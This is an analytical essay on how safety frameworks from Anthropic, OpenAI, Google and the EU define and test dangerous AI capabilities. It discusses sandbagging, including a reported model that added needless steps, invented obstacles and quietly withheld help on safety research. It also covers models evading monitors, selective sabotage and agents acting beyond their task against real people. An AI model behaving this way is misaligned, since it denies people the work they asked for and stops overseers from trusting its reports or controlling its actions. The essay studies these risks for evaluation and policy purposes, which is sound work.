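Repeating a test more times doesn't show whether a model that always fails is unable to do the task or is failing on purpose. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is unable, a 45% chance that it is able and will try, and a 5% chance that it is able but will always fail on purpose. Suppose also that an able model that tries has at least a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt. After 1,000 failures, the evaluator can practically rule out that the model is able and trying. The chance that it is unable rises to about 91%, and the chance that it is failing on purpose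 rises to about 9%. Another million failures wouldn't change either figure, because the model would fail every time in both cases.

Deliberate failure can also produce a wrong result on Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test. Under the test, a model whose sums are always one too high is trying to add and failing. A model that works out each sum correctly and then deliberately adds one would get the same result, so the evaluator would conclude that it can't add. The definition itself could still apply correctly to this model, because the best explanation of its answers might be that it is avoiding the correct sum. But the evaluator would need other evidence for that explanation, such as the model's written reasoning.

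#### Telling unwillingness from inability

Sometimes a score is too low to be due to ignorance. *Below-Chance Blindness* applies a method that psychologists use to detect people who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 30 or fewer correctly is about 1 in 25,000, so a person who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them.

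*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks option A on a four-option test will score about 25%, the same as guessing.

Another method is to compare a model's performance in two situations. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to an ability that may be unknown. It therefore tested models on data-analysis questions in a plain condition and in one that looked like a test of dangerous capabilities. The prompt in the second condition stated that a high score would lead to the removal of some of the model's capabilities. A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if a second language model read the full record and judged the mistake deliberate.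 This rule avoids counting honest errors as sandbagging, but it could miss a decision that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

The comparison also fails if the model underperforms in both conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a developer might deliberately train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, misleading an evaluator who is acting in good faith. Work in 2026 suggests that elicitation can fail on models built to resist training.

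### Evidence that models do less than they can

Models can underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and then told the models to aim for particular scores. Several closed models, whose weights are not public, lowered their scores markedly, and models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. Because the models were doing what the prompt asked, the experiment doesn't show that they would hide their abilities unprompted.

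Stronger evidence of unprompted underperformance comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the problem. Researchers had noticed that the model added unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself.

OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored essentially the same on both, which suggests that the safety versions weren't simply harder. The 16% is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra could have done on the safety versions.

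Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model explicitly decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams suggested that the model might treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly.

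If so, Astra was not hiding its abilities in order to mislead evaluators, but its scores on safety tasks still understated those abilities. Adding an instruction to be careful, which many evaluators might consider sensible, increased the gap by 50%.

OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of Astra. The model's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates could be higher, because these figures include only cases where the decision appeared in the reasoning.

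OpenAI reported in a safety overview of Astra that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to do so. The AI publication Transformer quotes the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, as stating that OpenAI would probably not catch covert sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. This statement concerns what would happen if the model tried to sandbag and is not evidence that it had.

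In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of sandbagging. This is evidence against frequent and obvious sandbagging, but how strongly it counts against covert sandbagging depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch it.

Anthropic reviewed 1,000 evaluation records from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for signs of deliberate underperformance. Of these, 597 came from biology tasks. Refusals are especially likely to lower a model's score on those tasks, so the evaluators used a "helpful-only" version of the model that is much less likely to refuse. The other 403 came from the final model on other tasks. A second model rated every record and flagged 20 for closer review, all from the final model's work on AI research and development. The threshold for flagging was low, so some or all of the 20 may have been harmless.

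Testing a helpful-only version of a model addresses refusals but doesn't guarantee full effort. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model that recognises a test may underperform to conceal risky abilities. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research used training to significantly reduce secret rule-breaking and intentional underperformance but could not eliminate them. OpenAI also warned that such training might teach a model to hide the behaviour more carefully. That would lower the measured rate of underperformance without making the test scores more accurate.

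## What current safety frameworks count as a capability

Safety frameworks are documents that contain capability thresholds and the rules for setting them. Three of the main ones are company policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Another is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

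### The wording of the thresholds

In early December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. That version contains four main thresholds.

| Risk | When a model or system meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It has the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
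| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist |
| Sabotage by an AI system | It is plausible that the system could, "if directed toward this goal", carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI-driven research doubles the rate of AI progress |

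The two weapons thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help, so the ability belongs to the people and the model together. The sabotage threshold resembles the conditional analysis, because it concerns what the system could do if something directed it towards sabotage. A model could meet this threshold without having a propensity to deceive or sabotage, since Anthropic lists evidence that a model lacks that propensity among the possible safeguards for this risk.

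The second half of the research threshold describes an effect, a doubling of the rate of progress, which means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year (a factor of 3 from more hardware and another factor of 3 from better algorithms), so the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic added in July that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. The same model could therefore meet this part of the threshold at a company whose other sources of progress are steady but not at one where they are shrinking.

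Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are consistent, but they show that a company can cross a "capability threshold" before any of its existing models has the capability.

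OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). It has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create known threats. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

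In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. "Could not rule out" describes uncertainty in the evidence and does not imply the thin reading of capability. OpenAI thought Astra might have a demanding ability and acted before it was sure.

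Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "provides" people with low to medium resources with help that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a further set of "tracked" capability levels in some areas, according to an updated announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

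Instead of listing thresholds like these, the EU Code requires each company that signs it to define its own measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities.

### The rules for testing

The same ability can pass or fail any of these thresholds depending on how hard testers try to elicit it. Anthropic's rules on this have become less specific over time. The first version of its policy, from 2023, included spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and required a sixfold buffer to leave room for models to improve before they reached a threshold.

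Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024. It replaced them with general requirements to match the effort expected of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It reasoned that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It had also struggled to follow its own rules. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

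Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has neither that test nor any rule about elicitation. The company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds, but says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

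Under OpenAI's more specific rules, evaluations should approximate everything that the relevant attacker could get the model to do. Testers should use the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task in steps) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, fine-tuning is also appropriate, because attackers could do it too. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since people may find better techniques later.

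Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code's rule on elicitation. Companies must use methods, such as fine-tuning, that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The Code also requires a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability, but doesn't specify how large it must be.

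| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in the threshold | "can", "could", "would be able to" | "can" | "provides" (2025 wording) | Companies choose their own |
| Who tests | Anthropic, with outsiders "as appropriate" | OpenAI, sometimes with outsiders | Google, with outsiders where required or appropriate | The company and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
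| How hard | "Significant effort" | As hard as the relevant attacker could | With suitable scaffolding (2025 wording) | State of the art, matched to likely misusers |
| Fine-tuning | Silent | If the weights will be public | No explicit rule (2025 wording) | Given as an example |
| Model without refusals | Silent | Yes | No explicit rule (2025 wording) | Has to avoid under-elicitation |
| Attempts or success rate | Silent | No number | No number | No number |
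| Margin for later improvement | No fixed margin, but expected progress counts for research | Results are a lower limit | Early-warning tests, and safeguards before a threshold | Required, size not fixed |

The row on attempts matters most for the model that solved its programming problem 2 times in 1,000. None of the four documents gives a number that would settle whether such a model is capable. The companies choose a number separately for each test. For example, the Future of Life Institute notes that some developers reported pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model with a 20% success rate would score 67% on pass@5 but 20% on single attempts.

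The EU's exceptions to independent testing are fairly broad. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments on elicitation in 7 of 12 company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic entry presumably reflects an older version of its policy. Anthropic may well still elicit capabilities as thoroughly as before, but outsiders can no longer check its work against a written standard.

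### Elicitation as a model of the attacker

Both OpenAI and the EU tie the effort of the testers to the effort of an attacker, which raises the question of which attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, treats elicitation as a way of representing different ones. AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways in which malicious users differ:

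- their technical skill in applying elicitation techniques
- their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers
- their access to computing power, which more complex methods require.

To see how much each of these could matter, suppose better tools would raise the model's success rate on the programming problem from 0.2% to 2% per attempt.

| User | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Can recognise a working program | Chance of ending up with one |
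|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.2% | 100 | No | 0.2% |
| Programmer | 0.2% | 100 | Yes | 18% |
| Programmer with better tools | 2% | 100 | Yes | 87% |
| Well-funded group with better tools | 2% | 1,000 | Yes | Almost 100% |

The weights are the same in every row. On this approach, whether the model "can" write the program depends on the kind of user, and a regulator can ask about the users it is worried about.

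The institute's techniques include using prompts that break a task into steps, giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to compare the results with a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data they use to develop their methods, fix glaring failures, and report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. The checklist overlaps with METR's guidelines for sorting failures, but METR focuses on how far to correct each failure, while the institute focuses on whose use of the model the elicitation is meant to represent.

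The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. If that is typical, better prompts and tools could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer, like the one in Anthropic's first policy, without anyone training a new model. The institute also suggests using strong elicitation to forecast what later models will do, reasoning that what takes expert effort today may soon be easy. It calls this approach promising but gives no results.

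### From threshold to verdict: Claude Mythos 5.1

Companies usually publish their verdicts in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives enough detail to follow the whole decision on whether the model met CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. To meet it, the model has to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps only hundreds of people in the world share. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used several indirect tests.

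#### Eight attempts at a design problem

One test was an RNA puzzle that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people since 2018. The model receives RNA sequences with numerical scores from an unknown experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. The problem itself is harmless, but the skill is useful for many kinds of biological design. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

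The participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software, a million tokens and very little prompting. Anthropic tested the final version of the model in eight independent attempts.

Anthropic had set two benchmarks. The model would pass the first if its average score was higher than 75% of the participants' scores, and the second if it was higher than the best participant's. Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both prediction and design, and its predictions were better than those of 90% of the participants. One of its eight attempts beat the best participant at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matched top performers in the US labour market, but did not report that the model had passed the second benchmark.

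Using the average mattered because under the thin reading, where one success is enough, that single attempt would have put the model above every human participant. But one success in eight is weak evidence of a reliable ability. It is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 53%, and even if the rate is exactly one in eight, there is a 34% chance that another eight attempts would contain no success. It also seems unfair to compare the model's best of eight attempts with the results of people who, judging from the card, had one attempt each. However, a real team could run the model eight times, though in biology finding the best attempt may take laboratory work.

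Anthropic also tried stronger elicitation. It gave the model 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens, and the reports and scores from eight attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had failed to improve their overall predictions. These results didn't count towards the benchmarks, because the human participants had not seen anyone else's attempts. Excluding them keeps the comparison with people fair, but an attacker would have no reason to avoid using earlier attempts.

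In the second automated test, also from Dyno, the model had to predict which of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless virus widely used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 again made eight attempts under each set of conditions. Its average score without special tools was higher than the score from a simple use of a program designed for protein data, so it passed that benchmark too.

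#### What the experts found

The model passed these benchmarks, but Anthropic regards the skills they measure as necessary for CB-2, not sufficient. It also asked specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The median rating from biologists was 2. Two chemists put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

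Anthropic mostly used an earlier helpful-only version for this work, though even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. The users had web search and research tools.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those teams did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

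This seems to me the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, because CB-2 is about replacing specialists. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But five teams are a very small sample, and the specialists were not necessarily among the few hundred best in the world. The specialists also noticed that two parts of a plan were in technical conflict, which the model had missed.

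#### The decision

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the CB-2 threshold. It gave four main reasons:

- The model rarely had ideas that experts considered new.
- It showed poor strategic judgment, and tended to accept a user's framing and reassure users about real obstacles.
- It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored the limits it had been told about.

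Anthropic reports that better prompts and software partly fixed these problems, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". In METR's terms, it treated the remaining gaps as real rather than spurious failures. That is reasonable if the effort was good enough, but Anthropic itself says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. It also suspects that the weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version than in the final model, which lowered its confidence somewhat. Removing refusals may therefore have made the model look more able in one way and less able in another.

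Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but it still restricted access to more of the model's biological abilities than it had for weaker models.

Anthropic used a different standard of proof for CB-1, the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model met this threshold, and treated it as though it did. In a related test of whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening, the model met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 viruses, and only once. Anthropic described the models it had tested as capable of evading some of the checks, "though they are not reliably successful at this task". "Capable" here doesn't require reliability, although the benchmark for concern required success on all ten viruses.

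Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions on both weapons thresholds. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. Anthropic again applied the wider safeguards.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on AI research rather than biology before the model's release. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR states that it was not trying to verify claims about any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic still had to decide what the results meant for the policy.

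### The readings of ability behind the texts

None of these frameworks uses the terms "thin" and "thick", so matching them to a reading requires interpretation. The thin reading still fits them badly, because UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, could in principle print the design of a weapon but would not significantly help a novice, replace a specialist or add to expected harm.

I think Anthropic's two weapons thresholds describe thick abilities of people working with a model. A specialist whose advice was right 2 times in 1,000 would be no substitute for a good one, unless the team could easily check every suggestion. The use of average scores in the RNA test also suggests this reading. The sabotage threshold is less demanding, because it only requires success to be "plausible". This could be a weaker standard of ability, on which a small chance of success is enough, or a weaker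 standard of evidence, on which we only need some reason to think the system would succeed. The text allows both readings, but a system known to succeed in 1% of attempts could meet the first standard and not the second.

OpenAI's framework combines a thick threshold with something close to the elicitation definition. It counts any ability that a capable attacker could bring out of the model. It also requires a version of the model that almost never refuses, so unwillingness doesn't count as inability. Abilities gained through fine-tuning count only if attackers will be able to fine-tune the model. Publishing a model's weights can therefore change which abilities it has under the framework, even though the weights stay the same.

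The EU Code also fits the elicitation definition, and it explicitly addresses deception, which covers models that fail on purpose. But it lets each company decide what success rate to require, so two signatories could test equally able models in the same way and reach opposite conclusions.

Google's wording from 2025 is the hardest to classify. If the threshold depends on expected harm, there is no need to decide whether a 0.2% success rate counts as an ability, because a rare success matters in proportion to how often people try and how much damage each success would do. A model that helps one attacker in 500 could then meet the threshold if the possible damage was large enough, even though a model that reliably helps with something minor would not.

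## Which reading should define a threshold

A capability threshold could apply as soon as a model has a small chance of success, or only once it tends to succeed. It could also depend on how much harm the model could contribute to, as in Google's 2025 wording.

### The case for a low-probability threshold

Some harms require only one success. If a model fails 998 times and then writes a program that breaks into a common type of server, the attacker can still copy that program and run it against thousands of servers without using the model again.

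A deployed model also gets far more attempts than testers can give it. Suppose one conversation in 10 million produces instructions for making a poison. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of revealing this, but a billion conversations with users would produce the instructions about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such cases. The method estimates the chance that each test query produces the behaviour, and measures how the highest of these chances rises as the number of queries grows. The rise is regular enough to support forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. The highest chance matters because one wording may work half the time even if the average across all queries is tiny, and whoever finds that wording can use it again.

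Occasional success may also be an early warning. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder. That difference could easily be chance, since two models with equal success rates would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

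The institute's next result was clearer, but it counts against relying on occasional successes as a warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network that both models broke into on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Sol would not have met even a threshold of one success, so its results would have given no warning. Partial progress may be a better sign. Before any model completed The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps.

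None of these arguments supports the thin reading itself. An event with a 1 in 10 million chance per conversation can be expected to happen in a billion conversations, but one with UNIFORM's chance of 1 in 10<sup>470</sup> can't.

### The case for a thick threshold

On the thin reading, every model has already crossed every threshold, so a company can't use the thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards. A low-probability threshold avoids this but may still apply to too many models. That matters because safeguards can make models refuse legitimate scientific questions, as METR (2026) notes.

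An attacker also needs to be able to find and use a successful attempt. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sets of laboratory instructions, two of which are correct, and the only way to check a set is to spend two weeks following it. Someone who tried them in random order would take almost 13 years, on average, to reach one that worked.

A dangerous answer also does not show that the model makes anyone more dangerous, because the same information may be easy to find elsewhere. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, distinguish "existence proofs" of a dangerous capability from evidence that a model systematically improves what non-experts can do. In an exercise, they asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and others with only public tools such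 as a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

The model produced expert-level instructions in all four areas, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological one. The model would therefore meet the threshold in all four areas if a single expert-level answer were enough, but only in the radiological area if the threshold required systematic improvement.

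Under the thick reading, someone still has to choose a success rate, because Gupta and colleagues' reliability criterion requires success across users "with a given frequency". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes a set of thresholds for lacking probabilities. A model meets one of them if, with its help, "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent". This doesn't specify whether one such person in a hundred would have to succeed, or most of them.

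### Capability as a limit on risk

In a post, Redwood Research avoids choosing between the thin and thick readings by defining a capability as an upper limit on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The post offers this as a practical definition because its author has no precise way to distinguish skills from propensities.

An evaluator finds the number in four steps:

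1. **Specify a measure of risk.** An example is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. **Construct a proxy task.** This is a task similar to the dangerous one, or an easier part of it. The evaluator might write programming problems in which a model tries to insert backdoors while the company's monitoring is running.
3. **Elicit capabilities.** A red team, which plays the part of the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
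4. **Extrapolate.** The evaluator uses the results to estimate a cautious limit for the real deployment.

Suppose the red team's results imply that at most 2 in 1,000 attempts would get a backdoor past the monitoring, and that the model will handle 5,000 programming tasks a month. Even if the model tried to insert a backdoor in every task, the company should expect no more than 10 successful backdoors a month. If the company will accept no more than one, it needs stronger safeguards.

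If the company used the model for only 500 tasks a month, the limit would fall to one, so the model's "capability" would fall by 90% without any change to the model. This measure makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it isn't what people ordinarily mean by ability.

An upper limit on a model's success rate can also be correct but much too high, as 100% is for UNIFORM. The limit is useful only if evaluators look for the lowest one that their evidence supports, and a careless test can make a weak model seem dangerous.

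#### Limiting what people could do

When the threat is a human attacker, Redwood Research suggests asking whether the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the whole group of lone terrorists who might use the model. The team can't match everyone who works on open models, but it can read the same published techniques as the terrorists.

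The comparison goes out of date as techniques improve, so evaluators have to repeat it. Repeating it is enough only while the company controls the weights. Once the company has published them, it can't take them back if a later test shows a higher risk.

#### Why elicitation may not give a limit

Limiting what a model might choose to do is harder, because evaluators need to know how well it would perform if it stopped holding back. Redwood Research describes several reasons why training may fail to show this.

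A model's best strategies may be unlike human ones. In a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to imitate people might give up a strategy that suits it and do worse. Reinforcement learning could in principle find such strategies, but there may be too many possible strategies to search. For example, a model could hide a message in ordinary text in a huge number of ways.

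Training may also require more than a handful of human demonstrations, which are expensive. Experiments with password-locked models are encouraging, because a few demonstrations recovered most of a hidden ability. But researchers can use such experiments only to check whether training recovers a level of performance they have already seen, and a model's true limit may be higher.

For some abilities, training may never settle on a good solution, however long it continues. Suppose a future model learns on the job for a month by updating an internal memory. It might have learned to do this by generalising from training on tasks that took days. Training it directly on month-long tasks may not work, in which case evaluators would have no reliable way to make it show what it could learn in a month.

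Finally, a model may hold back on only a few important tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only at secretly cooperating with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training will not correct the problem.

Developers can add a safety margin to allow for imperfect elicitation. But to choose its size, they need to know how far elicitation falls short, which is hard to measure when the model's true limit is unknown.

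### Matching the test to the threat

A natural proposal is to match testers to the threat, with the same number of attempts, the same skill and the same means of checking results. The AI Security Institute already relates its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. The three threats below all involve a model that succeeds on 0.2% of attempts.

#### Many free attempts

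Suppose someone uses the model to look for a way to break into a program running on their own computer. Nobody else sees the failures, and the user can easily tell when an attempt works. The user has an even chance of success within about 350 attempts and a 95% chance within about 1,500. The right statistic is therefore the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the user can make.

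Few attempts are free. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, 1,500 attempts would cost $75,000, which is too much for most individuals but not for a large criminal group.

#### Failures that may alert the defender

Now suppose the program is running on a bank's computers, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the bank, which then blocks the attacker for good. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *d* is the chance that the bank detects a failure, each attempt can end in three ways:

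- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and the bank detects it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*.
- It fails unnoticed, and the attacker tries again.

The series ends only in success or detection, so the chance that it ends in success is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* = 0.002 and *d* = 0.05, this is 0.002 / 0.0519, or about 4%. An attacker who would almost certainly succeed in private will probably be caught, after about 19 attempts on average.

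| Success rate per attempt | Bank detects 1% of failures | Bank detects 5% | Bank detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 46% |

In this case, when the bank detects 5% of failures, better elicitation that raises the success rate from 0.2% to 2% increases the attacker's overall chance of success from 4% to 29%.

The calculation assumes independent attempts by a single attacker. If twenty separate attackers each had a 4% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be better than even. An attacker who could build an accurate copy of the bank's system could also practise on it in private and use only the attack that worked, which would make this case equivalent to the previous one.

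Successful attacks can raise alarms too. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, a model that made no mistakes would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time.

The institute's simulations don't yet measure this. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy has stronger security, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below about 78%. But Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of a thick ability to break into networks like this one when nobody responds to the attack.

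#### A model acting on its own

A model that acts against its developer's wishes makes its own attempts, so the risk depends on how often it tries (its propensity) as well as how often it succeeds. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the task they were given. This happened in only a small number of runs, but it shows that a model may attempt something harmful that nobody asked for.

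Suppose a model handles a million tasks and attempts sabotage in 1 out of every 10,000. If each of these 100 attempts has a 0.2% chance of success, the model has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company notices 5% of failures and withdraws the model as soon as it notices one, the chance falls to about 4%. Detection is more useful here than against twenty separate attackers, because the company can withdraw every copy of the model at once. However, a model that could recognise good opportunities might attempt sabotage only when it was likely to succeed, so its success rate could be far higher than on the testers' average task.

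Carlsmith remarks that a model's unwillingness to show its abilities matters more for risks from a model acting on its own than for misuse. If testers are about as good at eliciting abilities as the people who might misuse the model, those people probably can't elicit an ability that the testers couldn't. But a model acting on its own doesn't need anyone to elicit its abilities, so it could deliberately fail the test and succeed later.

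For misuse, it may be enough to use testers who match the attackers. For sabotage, evaluators also need evidence that the model was really trying. Redwood Research thinks that training a model to be helpful with everything would probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, because that reluctance would show up on many training tasks. A tendency to sabotage only a few strategically important tests might survive this training.

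#### What matching leaves open

The three cases support a thick threshold if it applies to the whole series of attempts rather than a single one. A model should meet the threshold when a particular user, or the model itself, would have more than a stated chance of success given realistic attempts, checks and penalties for failure. The stated chance should be lower when the potential harm is greater. A 4% chance might be acceptable if an attacker could only deface a website, but not if they could start a pandemic.

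Companies still have to decide which threats to consider, and a company that wanted its model to stay below a threshold could assume an unskilled attacker who makes few attempts. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In the incident described above, the institute had given its agents internet access because an attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations until it had introduced tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during the tests.

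### What people can do with a model's help

Testing a model on its own leaves out what its users contribute and what they get wrong. The largest study of this in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

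Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, with no limit on the number of attempts. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

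| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
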